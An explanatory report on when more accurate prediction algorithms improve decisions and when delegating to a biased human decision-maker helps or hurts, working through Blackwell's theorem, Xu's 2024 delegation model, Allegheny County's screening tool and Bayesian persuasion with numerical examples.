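# When a more accurate algorithm helps a decision-maker, and when a human in the loop makes decisions worse

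## The question, and the case in which more accuracy always helps

In algorithm-assisted decision-making, a statistical model predicts something uncertain, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a tumour is malignant, and someone uses the prediction to choose an action. An organisation can act on the prediction directly, or it can show the prediction to a person who knows other things about the case and let that person decide. More accurate predictions lead to better decisions only under certain conditions, and the same is true of letting a person overrule the algorithm.

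In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, call screeners decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a predictive model in August 2016, according to its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which describes the model as a support for professional judgement rather than a replacement. The model uses records the county already holds to estimate the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, and the screener sees the result as a score from 1 to 20. In a simplified version of this system, which Xu (2024) uses as a leading example in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, reports with a high enough score go straight to investigation, and a social worker, who has contextual information that the algorithm lacks, decides the rest.

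The real system is less automatic. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household sets the default to "investigate", and a score of 1 to 12 with all children aged seven or older sets it to "do not investigate". Supervisors can override either default and "do so regularly". The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) shows that between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the default in 61% of the reports that the tool had flagged for investigation. But the simplified version is easier to reason about and is enough to state the problem.

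The first question is whether final decisions improve when the county improves its model. The second is whether, for a given model, a social worker who sees the score makes better decisions than the county would by following the score alone. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the other. Decisions could improve with every upgrade and still be worse than they would be without the social worker, or the social worker could help even though decisions get worse after an upgrade.

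The county in this example is the *principal*, the person or organisation that owns the decision and chooses who or what makes it. The social worker is the *human decision-maker*, who sees the prediction, has private information and may be given the decision. The principal *automates* a case by acting directly on the prediction, and *delegates* a case by giving the human the final decision. In Xu's version of Allegheny, the county uses *selective automation*, which means it automates some cases and delegates the rest, depending on the prediction. A *required human* is a rule that the human must decide every case.

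This report also distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. *Stand-alone accuracy* is how often the algorithm would be right if the county always followed it. *System accuracy* is how often the final decision is right, whoever makes it.

### States, signals, posteriors and cutoffs

The *state* is the fact that matters but that nobody can yet observe, which here is whether a child is in serious danger. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 reports concern such a child. Before learning anything else about a report, the county should put the probability of danger at 10%, which is called the *prior*.

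A *signal* is anything that turns up more often in one state than in another. Suppose a model marks a report "high" for 80 of the 100 children in danger and for 180 of the 900 others. Of the 260 "high" reports, 80 are about children in danger, so the probability of danger after a "high" is 80/260, or about 31%. After a "low" it is 20/740, or about 3%. These updated probabilities are called *posteriors*, and Bayes' rule is the general formula for calculating them.

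The two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs (26% of reports at 31%, 74% at 3%), average to the prior. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* shows that this is true of every signal. A signal can therefore only spread the estimates out, raising some and lowering others, and a better signal spreads them farther. A perfect signal would put 100 reports at 100% and 900 at zero, while a useless one would leave all 1,000 at 10%.

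To act on a posterior, the county needs a *cutoff*, the probability above which it investigates. The cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a child in danger does 9 units of harm and a needless investigation does 1, then when the probability of danger is q, the expected harm is 9q from doing nothing and 1 − q from investigating. These are equal at q = 10%, so the county should investigate anything above that. In general, the cutoff is the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from the two mistakes.

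The 9-to-1 ratio is realistic. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery at a probability of 10% or more, which implies accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. When the developers' colleagues consulted clinicians in different countries, the defensible cutoffs ranged from 5% to 40%, so competent people with the same information can want different actions. Those cutoffs imply that a miss is anywhere from 19 times to 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

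All of this assumes that the forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that of the cases with a forecast of x, a share x turn out true. For example, among all reports given a forecast of 80%, the child is in danger in 80%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that anyone who maximises expected payoff can treat calibrated forecasts as the true probabilities, and that only calibrated forecasts have this property for every possible decision.

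A perfectly calibrated model can still be uninformative, however. A model that gave every report in the example a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would add nothing to the prior. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, uses this case to distinguish calibration from accuracy. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, compare two forecasts for a place where it rains half the time. The first is always 50%. The second is almost always a correct 0% or 100%, but on a few days it is 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or the reverse. The second forecast is slightly miscalibrated, but every decision-maker does at least as well with it as with the first.

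### Blackwell's theorem

Which of two predictions is better may depend on the decision they are used for. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a stricter standard, taken from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, that covers all decisions. One signal is *more informative* than another if every rational decision-maker acting alone does at least as well with it, whatever the payoffs.

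There are infinitely many decisions, so we can't compare two signals on each one. Blackwell's theorem gives an equivalent condition that doesn't mention decisions. Signal A is more informative than signal B exactly when someone who has A could produce B by adding random noise.

In an example from QuantEcon, the state is equally likely to be yes or no, one signal is right 80% of the time, and another is right 60% of the time. Reversing the 80% signal at random one time in three makes it right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, so the result is a perfect substitute for the 60% signal. Anyone who holds the 80% signal can therefore copy whatever plan the holder of the 60% signal would follow and get the same results. She can usually do better, and she never has to do worse, because she can ignore whatever does not help her. Adding noise to the 60% signal cannot turn it into the 80%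 one.

The other half of the theorem is harder to prove. If noise cannot turn A into B, then B is strictly better for some decision. Blackwell proved this for two states in 1951. Sherman and Stein extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

When two signals each have only two values, the more informative one is the one whose pair of posteriors encloses the other pair, a quick test that Xu also uses. In the QuantEcon example, the 80% signal leads to posteriors of 20% and 80%, which enclose the weaker signal's 40% and 60%. Often neither pair encloses the other. Blackwell's ordering then does not rank the two signals, and which is better depends on who is using it and for what.

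In the definition, "lone" means that the decision-maker chooses for herself after seeing the signal, that she can read it without effort or expense, and that nobody else changes their behaviour because she has it.

### Accuracy is not informativeness

Suppose 10% of people have a condition, and the stakes are the same as before (a loss of 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm). A rule that always answers "no" is right for 90% of people but worthless. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns about this trap in screening for rare conditions. A broad test that catches every case but wrongly flags 15% of all people is right for 85%. Out of 100 people, the "no" rule misses 10 cases, an average loss of 0.90 per person. The broad test produces 15 false alarms, an average loss of 0.15. The less accurate option therefore has one-sixth the average loss.

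The broad test is more informative than no test, and, as Blackwell implies, someone who only wants to be right does no worse with it. The test flags 25 people in 100, of whom 10 have the condition, so the posterior probability of the condition after a flag is 40%. Someone who cares only about being right therefore answers "no" even after a flag, and is still right 90% of the time. Someone with 9-to-1 stakes treats everyone who is flagged. The 85% figure applies to someone who follows every flag even though she cares only about being right.

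*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy measures the harm from mistakes only where both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. It also found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two research conferences, ICML and FAccT, in 2024, with a share above 50%. Van Calster and colleagues call accuracy "improper" at most cutoffs that matter in medicine, meaning that a model with the wrong probabilities can score higher than one with the right ones. In the broad test, the correct probability for people with a flag is 40%. If the model gives that figure and the cutoff is 10%, doctors treat them all and accuracy is 85%. If a faulty model gave the same people 5%, doctors would treat nobody and accuracy would rise to 90%.

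Add a narrow test, which never flags a healthy person but finds only half of the cases.

| Rule | Stand-alone accuracy | Average cost if a miss costs 9 | Average cost if a miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Broad test | 85% | 0.15 | 0.15 (0.10 if the user ignores it) |
| Narrow test | 95% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The narrow test is the most accurate of the three and the best choice when the two errors are equally bad. It is better than the broad test until a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and beyond that the broad test is better. Neither is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense, as their posteriors show: 0% and 40% for the broad test, and about 5% and 100% for the narrow one. Blackwell showed in 1953 that with two states the comparison depends on the two kinds of error, and each of these tests is better on one kind.

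Flores and colleagues recommend measures such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, which in effect averages the loss from mistakes over all possible cutoffs. A constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09, the broad test 0.06 and the narrow test 0.05 (lower is better). The Brier score improves on accuracy here by ranking the useless rule last, but it still ranks the narrow test first, which is wrong for anyone with 9-to-1 stakes. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over the cutoffs that users might plausibly have, which seems right but requires somebody to say what the stakes are.

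### The benchmark: a human who never makes things worse

So far, one decision-maker has had one signal. Now suppose the social worker decides with two, the algorithm's prediction and their own information. Under the most favourable assumptions, the social worker wants exactly what the county wants, knows how reliable each signal is, and can study a case without spending any time or effort. They can always ignore their own information and follow the algorithm, which gives the same result as automation, so they do at least as well as automation whatever the stakes. They also do at least as well as they would without the prediction, because they can ignore it.

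*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) starts from the point that, with optimal use, access to AI "cannot worsen performance". In that model, a more capable AI always helps, but it helps less when the human is already an expert or when its information overlaps with what the human knows.

A worked example shows how much, or how little, this guarantees. The prior is 50%, both errors cost the same, the human alone is right 80% of the time, and the algorithm is right with probability p. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. In 100 cases, on average:

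| | Both right | Only the human right | Only the algorithm right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.70 | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| p = 0.90 | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |

A choice is needed only when the human and the algorithm disagree, and the best policy then is to side with whichever is more reliable. At p = 0.70 that is the human. Both are right in 56% of cases and the human alone is right in another 24%, so system accuracy is 80%. At p = 0.90 it is the algorithm. Both are right in 72% of cases and the algorithm alone is right in another 18%, so system accuracy is 90%. For every p above one half, system accuracy is the larger of p and 0.80.

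So more accuracy never hurts, but it does not always help. Improving the algorithm's accuracy from 60% to 79% does not change the final decision, because the human rightly overrules it whenever they disagree. Above 80%, every gain in the algorithm's accuracy makes the final decision more accurate by the same amount, and the human adds nothing.

That last conclusion depends on the stakes, though. If p stays at 0.90 and a miss again costs 9, the posterior after a "no" from the algorithm is 10%, exactly at the cutoff. Following the algorithm then costs an average of 0.50 per case, the same as acting every time. After a "no" from the human the posterior is 20%, so someone relying only on the human's judgment should act every time, again at an average cost of 0.50. With both sources, the human can hold back only when both point to "no", where the posterior is below 3%. This lowers the average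 cost to 0.23, less than half of what it was, even though the human adds nothing to accuracy.

The example also gives the algorithm the same reliability in every case, but in practice reliability usually varies. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, let the algorithm's assessment x vary from case to case. If x is calibrated, automation is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A calibrated algorithm that is 99% sure in half of its cases and 51% sure in the other half is right 75% of the time on its own. A human who is right 80% of the time in both halves should follow the algorithm in the first half and their own judgement in the second. System accuracy is then 89.5%, well above that of either alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) connects it to how much the human's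 and the algorithm's mistakes overlap.

Even with an ideal human, a more accurate algorithm can be less useful if its information overlaps with what the human already has. Blackwell proved in 1951 that replacing a signal with a more informative one also improves any combination of that signal with an independent source, but this can fail when the sources are not independent. Suppose that the human is right 80% of the time, the prior is 50%, and a false alarm carries a loss of 7, against 3 for a miss. A new algorithm that is right 80% of the time, but only because it reproduces the human's own judgement, leaves the average loss at 1.00. An older algorithm that is right 75% of the time, with independent errors, reduces it to 0.78. The new algorithm is therefore less useful to this human, although it is more informative on its own. The claim that more accuracy always helps holds only if "more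 accuracy" means more information on top of what the human already has.

With that understood, the principal in the benchmark has an easy life. She should buy the most informative algorithm she can get and show its output to the human, and a rule requiring a human to decide every case would cost her nothing but wages. Four assumptions make this possible, and each can fail:

1. The human shares the principal's goals. If the county's cutoff is 10% and the social worker's is 30%, perhaps because investigations mean more work for the social worker, they want different actions for every report in between. The range from 10% to 30% is their *disagreement interval*.

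2. Effort is free. Allegheny's intake office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, and looking closely at a case takes time. A person with a good prediction on the screen may work less on the case because of it, which is *effort crowd-out*.

3. The human's beliefs are correct. People can trust their own judgement too much or the algorithm too little. They can also treat two sources as independent when both rest on the same evidence, and so count that evidence twice. This is *correlation neglect*.

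4. The algorithm serves the principal. The benchmark takes the prediction to be an honest report of a probability, and an algorithm that serves some other end need not provide one.

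## When to let a biased but informed human decide

In the benchmark, the human and the principal want the same thing. If their goals differ, letting the human decide still makes use of what they know and the algorithm doesn't, but they will use some of that freedom to pursue their own goals. Economists call this the delegation problem, and they had studied it for decades before anyone applied it to prediction algorithms.

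### Delegation without an algorithm

In the classic model, which Holmström introduced in 1977, a principal must choose a number, such as a budget. The right number depends on something that only an agent knows, and the agent always wants a slightly higher number than the principal does. The principal can't use payments to correct this, so she can only limit which numbers the agent may choose. As Ball and Gao (2023) explain in *Benefiting from Bias*, she can benefit from what the agent knows only by giving the agent discretion, but that discretion also lets the agent bias the decision.

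Holmström's solution is to cap the agent's choice. Suppose the right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent wants a number that is b higher, and the principal loses the square of any error. She should then let the agent choose anything up to 1 − b. If b is 0.1, the cap is 0.9. The agent then chooses their preferred number when the right one is below 0.8, and 0.9 when it is higher, where the right number averages 0.9. The principal's average loss is about 0.009, compared with about 0.083 if she ignored the agent and always chose 0.5.

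A small conflict, b, does the principal little harm here because the loss is mostly b squared. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, point out that the cap then restrains the agent only in the highest cases. As b grows, the cap restrains the agent in more cases, and once b reaches 0.5 the principal does just as well by deciding alone.

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out the best set of permitted decisions for a much wider variety of preferences. They found that a single unbroken range is best when the two sides' preferences are similar enough. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, study a principal who doesn't know the agent's preferences and judges every rule by its worst case. She should still permit an unbroken range when the decision is a single number. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the principal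 instead lacks a reliable prior over the circumstances that may arise, and she chooses the rule that minimises her maximum possible regret.

A principal can't cap an agent's choice when the decision is yes or no. In any single case, she either lets the agent choose or makes the choice herself. She can still control which cases the agent gets.

### Xu's model

Xu's 2024 working paper models this choice. The state is "yes" or "no", and the decision is whether to act or hold back. The principal and the human both see an algorithm's prediction, which gives them a shared probability of "yes", the *forecast*. The human also has a private signal, either "yes" or "no". After seeing the forecast, the principal either decides the case or hands it to the human, who decides using both the forecast and the private signal.

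The principal and the human have different cutoffs. A bank manager, for example, may be more afraid of risky loans than the bank's shareholders would like. As in Holmström's model, no payments can bring them into line. Everyone knows both cutoffs and the reliability of both signals, and the human applies Bayes' rule without error. The cutoff is therefore the only thing wrong with the human. (Xu also lets the principal design the algorithm, which the next section takes up.)

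### The condition for delegating

Xu's central result is that delegating a case is strictly better than deciding it directly exactly when the human's two possible posteriors fall on opposite sides of the disagreement interval. This means that the human and the delegator must both want to hold back if the human's private signal is "no", and both want to act if it is "yes".

Xu proves this with a diagram of payoffs, but a little algebra is enough. Let m be the forecast, w the probability of a private "yes", and H and L the posteriors after a private "yes" and "no". Posteriors average to the probability before the signal, so m = wH + (1 − w)L. Let c be the principal's cutoff and k the sum of the harms from the two kinds of mistake. At any probability x, the principal's gain from acting rather than holding back is k(x − c). With the county's 9-to-1 stakes, this is 10(x − 0.1).

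Suppose first that the human would take the same action whatever the private signal is. The principal could have chosen that action herself, so she can't gain by delegating, and she loses if she would have chosen a different one.

Now suppose that the human acts after a "yes" and holds back after a "no". Two comparisons settle the matter:

- If the principal would otherwise have acted, delegating changes only the "no" cases, and her gain is (1 − w)k(c − L). This is positive only if L is below her cutoff.
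- If she would otherwise have held back, delegating changes only the "yes" cases, and her gain is wk(H − c). This is positive only if H is above her cutoff.

On her own, she would pick the better of the two fixed actions, so delegating has to beat both. This requires her cutoff c to lie between L and H. The human's cutoff must also lie between L and H, because otherwise the private signal wouldn't change what the human does.

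Xu's abstract states the result more loosely, saying that delegation is optimal if and only if the principal would have made the same decision as the human had she seen the human's information. The information must also be able to change the decision. If both would act whatever the private signal was, they agree, but delegating achieves nothing.

H and L must therefore be farther apart than the two cutoffs are. If the human's signal is right 80% of the time in both states, H and L are never more than 0.6 apart, so a human whose cutoff differs from the principal's by more than that should never get the decision. But a smaller difference isn't enough to justify letting the human decide, as an example will show.

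### A worked example

Suppose the principal's cutoff is 0.5, so that both mistakes are equally bad and she cares only about system accuracy. The human's cutoff is 0.7, and the human's private signal is right 80% of the time. These numbers and all the figures in the rest of this section are new calculations from the model's assumptions and do not come from Xu.

Odds make the arithmetic easier. A signal that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of "yes" by four when it is a "yes" and divides them by four when it is a "no". The human's cutoff of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, and the principal's to even odds. Three forecasts mark the points where something changes:

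- At 0.368 (odds of 7 to 12), a private "yes" is just enough to take the human to 0.7. Below this, the human never acts.
- At 0.80 (4 to 1), a private "no" takes the posterior to exactly 0.5. Above this, the principal would want to act even after a "no".
- At 0.903 (28 to 3), a private "no" takes the posterior to exactly 0.7. Above this, the human always acts, and so follows the algorithm.

| Forecast m | What the human does | Accuracy if the principal delegates | Accuracy if she follows the forecast |
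|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.368 | Never acts | 1 − m | 1 − m |
| 0.368 to 0.80 | Follows the private signal | 0.80 | The larger of m and 1 − m, which is below 0.80 |
| 0.80 to 0.903 | Follows the private signal | 0.80 | m, which is above 0.80 |
| Above 0.903 | Always acts | m | m |

Delegating helps the principal only when the forecast is between 0.368 and 0.80. The gain is largest at 0.5, where she could do no better than chance on her own.

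Delegating hurts when the forecast is between 0.80 and 0.903. Take 100 cases with a forecast of 0.85. If the principal acts in all of them, she is right in 85. If she delegates, the human gets a private "no" signal in 29 cases on average and holds back in all of them, though 17 are really "yes" cases. The human prevents 12 false alarms but adds 17 misses, so accuracy falls to 80%. The human knows that the posterior after a "no" is 59%, but wants at least 70% before acting. The quick test doesn't catch the problem because the two posteriors, 0.59 and 0.96, are 0.37 apart, almost twice the distance between the cutoffs.

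The human's bias is also a problem at low forecasts, though a milder one. A human who shared the principal's cutoff would help at any forecast from 0.20 to 0.80. Between 0.20 and 0.368, a private "yes" should change the decision, but it doesn't raise the biased human's estimate to his cutoff of 0.7. The principal loses some help in that range, but she is no worse off than she would be without a human.

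The direction of the human's bias determines the forecasts at which letting them decide does harm. This human is reluctant to act, so the harm occurs at high forecasts, where acting is the right default. If the human's cutoff were 0.3 instead of 0.7, they would be too eager to act, and the harm would occur at forecasts from 0.097 to 0.20.

Suppose again that the county wants to investigate when the chance of danger is at least 10%, the social worker only when it is at least 30%, and that the social worker's own information is right 80% of the time. By the same method, delegating helps for forecasts from about 10% to 31% and hurts from 31% to 63%. Investigating all of 100 reports with a forecast of 40% means 60 needless investigations, or 60 units of harm. The social worker would cut the needless investigations to 12 but miss 8 children in danger, at 9 units each, for a total of 84 units.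 So a county with a reluctant social worker should automate the high scores, roughly as in Xu's simplified version of Allegheny. Reports below 10% can go to the social worker too, because nobody would investigate them anyway.

### More misalignment never helps

Xu calls one human more misaligned than another if their disagreement interval contains the other's and extends beyond it. Replacing a human with a more misaligned one who has the same information never makes the principal better off, and makes her worse off at some forecasts. If the human's cutoff rises from 0.7 to 0.9, their behaviour changes only when the posterior is between 0.7 and 0.9, where the principal wants to act but the human no longer acts.

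| Human's cutoff | Forecasts at which delegating helps | Forecasts at which delegating hurts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.80 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.27 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.69 and 0.80 to 0.97 |
| 0.95 | None | 0.50 to 0.99 |

The last two rows show a second way that delegating can hurt the principal. At a forecast of 0.6, a human with a cutoff of 0.9 won't act even after a private "yes". The principal would have acted on the forecast alone, so by her standards the human always makes the wrong decision at that forecast. At a cutoff of 0.95, the human is no use to her at any forecast, even though the human's information is as good as in the first row.

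This result depends on the human already having the information. Ball and Gao return to the choice of a number rather than a yes-or-no decision, and let the agent choose how hard to work to learn the state. They show that, over a range of assumptions about how burdensome that effort is, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none. An agent who learns nothing will choose whichever decision looks best on average, so the principal can encourage effort by forbidding that decision. If the agent is unbiased, it is also the decision she would want from an uninformed agent, so forbidding it hurts her as well. If the agent is slightly biased, their fallback differs from hers, and she can forbid it with less harm to herself. The argument covers only small biases, and it doesn't apply to a human who already has the information when the case arrives.

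### What a required human costs

If the principal can choose case by case whether to delegate, she can avoid the harmful range by deciding those cases herself. She can't do this under a rule that a human must decide everything. Xu shows that whenever the two cutoffs differ and neither value of the private signal is conclusive, delegating is strictly worse than deciding directly at some forecast. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, both of the human's posteriors rise smoothly with it, so at some point one of them has to pass through the disagreement interval, where the human does what the principal doesn't want.

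To measure the loss in accuracy, suppose the human is the one from the example, the prior is 50%, and the algorithm is right 85% of the time in both states. Its forecast is then 0.85 in half of the cases and 0.15 in the other half. When the forecast is 0.15, the human never acts and is right 85% of the time. When it is 0.85, the human follows the private signal and is right 80% of the time. System accuracy is the average, 82.5%.

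| Algorithm's stand-alone accuracy | System accuracy with a required human | Change due to the human, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77.5% | +2.5 |
| 85% | 82.5% | −2.5 |
| 90% | 85% | −5 |
| 95% | 95% | 0 |

The human starts to make decisions worse once the algorithm is right more than 80% of the time. The loss grows as the algorithm improves, because the human keeps overruling "yes" predictions that are increasingly likely to be correct. It reaches close to 5 points at 90.3% accuracy, then drops to zero because from there on the human acts on every "yes" prediction. At 95%, the rule causes no loss, but the human contributes nothing.

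The first row matters as much as the others. Xu shows that harmful forecasts exist, but a required human may still do better than full automation overall, depending on how often the algorithm's forecasts fall in the harmful range and how often they fall in the helpful one. Suppose half of the forecasts are 0.6 and the other half are 0.85. Following the algorithm every time is right in 72.5% of cases, and a required human is right in 80%, so if these were the only two options, the human should stay. Selective automation, which delegates the cases at 0.6 to the human and acts directly on those at 0.85, beats both at 82.5%. Xu also treats choosing case by case as a different problem from choosing one system for everybody in advance.

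To automate selectively, though, the principal has to know how reliable the human is to find where the harmful range begins, and she also needs the human's cutoff to find where it ends. Suppose she believes the human is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 90%. She will automate cases with a forecast of 0.85 and be right in 85% of them, when the human would have been right in 90%. Xu assumes she knows both the reliability and the cutoff, and describes estimating them from data as an important next step, because it is hard to tell from someone's decisions whether they have unusual preferences or unusual information.

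For the same reason, it is hard to say how much this model explains. Xu suggests that misaligned preferences may be why teams of humans and algorithms so often do worse than expected. However, a human who has the right cutoff but misjudges the evidence could also overrule good predictions too often, and Xu lists distinguishing these two explanations as a question for future research.

### When a better-informed human is worse

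In Xu's model, a principal who has to delegate can do worse by choosing the best-informed human available. We can see this by keeping the cutoffs at 0.5 and 0.7, fixing the forecast at 0.85, and varying how often the human's private signal is right.

A human whose private signal is right 70% of the time always acts, because a private "no" lowers the posterior only from 0.85 to just under 0.71, which is still above the human's cutoff of 0.7. System accuracy is therefore 85%. Once the signal is right more than 70.8% of the time, a "no" lowers the posterior below the cutoff and the human holds back. The decision is then right only as often as the private signal, so system accuracy drops to about 71%. It rises with the human's reliability after that, but doesn't get back to 85% until the signal is right 85% of the time. Between 70.8% and 85% reliability, the principal would rather delegate to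 a less informed human, such as the one who is right 70% of the time.

The drop can happen only when the forecast already favours the action the human likes less. Slightly better information then gives the human a reason to switch to the other action, but not one the principal would accept. Xu notes a similar finding by Alonso and Matouschek, in which a principal sometimes gives less discretion to an agent with a larger informational advantage.

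The principal avoids this loss if she may keep the decision. With the less reliable human, she was indifferent between delegating and acting on the forecast, because both gave her 85%. When the human improves and delegating becomes worse, she acts on the forecast and still gets 85%. Xu proves that every such drop starts from a point where the principal was gaining nothing from delegation, so she can always avoid it by deciding for herself. A better-informed human can therefore hurt the principal only if a rule requires her to let the human decide.

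That reassurance depends on the private signal having only two values. Suppose the forecast is 0.5 and the human's signal is right 80% of the time. The human's posteriors are then 0.2 and 0.8, and delegating gives an accuracy of 80%. Now suppose the human learns something that splits the "yes" cases evenly into a group at 0.65 and a group at 0.95. This is more information in Blackwell's sense, because the human could ignore the distinction and recover the original signal. But a human with a cutoff of 0.7 will act only on the group at 0.95. The cases at 0.65 make up a quarter of the total, and the human is now wrong in 65% of them, up from 35%. System accuracy falls from 80% to 72.5%. Taking the decision back wouldn't help the principal, because on her own she would be right only half the time.

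Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, reach the same conclusion in a version of Holmström's model. They compare an expert, who always knows the state, with amateurs who have the same bias but can't tell certain states apart. If there are at least four states and the bias is neither very small nor very large, the principal strictly prefers some amateur to the expert, even when she chooses the best set of permitted decisions for each. The agent may also prefer to be an amateur, because a principal can safely give more discretion to someone who knows less. Their example is a defence lawyer who would have to report a client's plan to commit perjury, and who therefore avoids asking the client very detailed questions.

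## How a more accurate prediction can lower the principal's payoff

Xu shows that a more accurate algorithm can leave a principal worse off even when she chooses case by case whether to delegate, and so never has to accept a human decision that she expects to be worse than her own. The human sees the prediction too, and a stronger prediction can make them so sure of one answer that their own information no longer changes their decision. The principal then loses the benefit of information that only the human had, and she can't recover it by making the decision herself.

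### An upgrade that makes decisions worse

The principal and human are the same as before, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.7, and the human's private signal is right 80% of the time. The prior is 50%. Without an algorithm, a "yes" signal raises the human's estimate to 80%, which is enough to act, and a "no" lowers it to 20%. The human follows the signal, so the principal delegates every case and gets an accuracy of 80%.

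Now add an algorithm that is equally reliable in both states, and let the principal make the best choice after each prediction. (Xu argues mostly from diagrams, so the numbers here and below are new calculations from the model.)

| Algorithm's stand-alone accuracy | Forecast after "no" / "yes" | Accuracy after a "no" prediction | Accuracy after a "yes" prediction | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
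| No algorithm | 0.50 | – | – | 80% |
| 60% | 0.40 / 0.60 | 80% (human follows the private signal) | 80% (human follows the private signal) | 80% |
| 70% | 0.30 / 0.70 | 70% (nobody acts) | 80% (human follows the private signal) | 75% |
| 80% | 0.20 / 0.80 | 80% (nobody acts) | 80% (principal acts or delegates) | 80% |
| 90% | 0.10 / 0.90 | 90% (nobody acts) | 90% (principal acts) | 90% |

The "no" predictions cause the trouble in the 70% row. Of 100 cases with that prediction, 30 are "yes" cases. A private "yes" signal raises the human's estimate from 30% to 63%. The principal would act at 63%, but the human acts only at 70% or above, so the human never acts and is wrong in 30 cases. Following the private signal would have produced only 20 errors. The principal can decide these cases herself, but she would have only the 30% forecast, so she wouldn't act either and would make the same 30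 errors.

System accuracy drops when the forecast after a "no" prediction falls below 0.368, because even a private "yes" then leaves the human's belief below 0.7, as in the earlier example. An algorithm that is right with probability p leaves a forecast of 1 − p after a "no", so the drop occurs once p passes 0.632. The private signal then no longer affects the decision after a "no", and system accuracy falls from 80% to about 72%. It then rises as (p + 0.80)/2 and returns to 80% only when the algorithm itself is right 80% of the time, so this principal would be better off with no algorithm than with one whose accuracy is between 63% and 80%.

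None of this contradicts Blackwell's theorem, which covers only a lone decision-maker. Here the prediction also changes what somebody else does.

The same result can occur when some errors count more than others. In the earlier example, the county wants to investigate at a 10% chance of danger and the social worker at 30%, with 100 children in danger among every 1,000 reports. Without a model, the social worker investigates whenever their own information points to danger. If that information is right 80% of the time, they miss 20 children, at 9 units of harm each, and make 180 needless investigations, at 1 unit each, for a total of 360 units. Suppose a model then marks 70% of the children in danger as "high", along with 30% of the others. Among the 660 reports marked "low", the chance of danger is 4.5%, and it rises only to 16% when the social worker's own information points to danger. They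 therefore investigate none of these reports and miss 30 children, which is 270 units of harm. The "high" reports add 180 units, bringing the total to 450, a quarter more than with no model.

The harm shrinks as the human's goals come closer to the principal's. In the accuracy example, a human with a cutoff of 0.6 stops using the private signal when the algorithm reaches 73% accuracy, and system accuracy then falls to 76%. With a cutoff of 0.55, the drop comes when the algorithm reaches 77% and is less than two points. System accuracy does not drop when the human and the principal have the same cutoff.

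Xu's Proposition 10 shows that whenever the two cutoffs differ and neither value of the private signal is conclusive, there is some prior, and some limit on how good the algorithm can be, at which providing no algorithm is strictly better than providing the best one available. It does not show how common these cases are.

### Persuading someone who knows what you are doing

If showing the whole prediction can hurt, the principal has to decide how much of it to show. Economists call this problem *Bayesian persuasion*. A sender chooses how much a signal will reveal, and a receiver sees the result and acts on it. The receiver is fully rational and knows how the sender designed the signal.

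The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant, guilty or not. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone if the investigation revealed nothing, and convict only the 30 if it revealed everything. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that sorts the defendants into two groups, one with all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, and the other with the remaining 40, who are all innocent. The judge convicts all 60 in the first group because each is exactly 50% likely to be guilty. She knows that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor planned the investigation this way, but convicting any one of them is as likely to be right as acquitting.

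Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the only restriction on a signal's posteriors is that they average to the prior. The sender can therefore find the best signal using a graph of the sender's expected payoff at each belief the receiver might hold. A signal with two possible posteriors gives the sender an expected payoff equal to the height, at the prior, of the straight line between their two points on the graph. The sender looks for the line that is highest at the prior.

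The judge ends up exactly at her cutoff, as is typical. If she were more than willing to convict the first group, the prosecutor could add another innocent defendant to it and still get a conviction.

Xu applies this method to a sender, the principal, who wants correct decisions. The receiver also has a private signal, and the principal can decide a case herself when the prediction is strong enough.

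### The best prediction to show

Everything turns on the forecast at which the human starts or stops using the private signal, which Xu calls ρ (rho). Let h be the human's cutoff, q₁ the chance of a private "yes" when the state is "yes", and q₀ the chance of a private "no" when the state is "no". For a human who is more reluctant to act than the principal,

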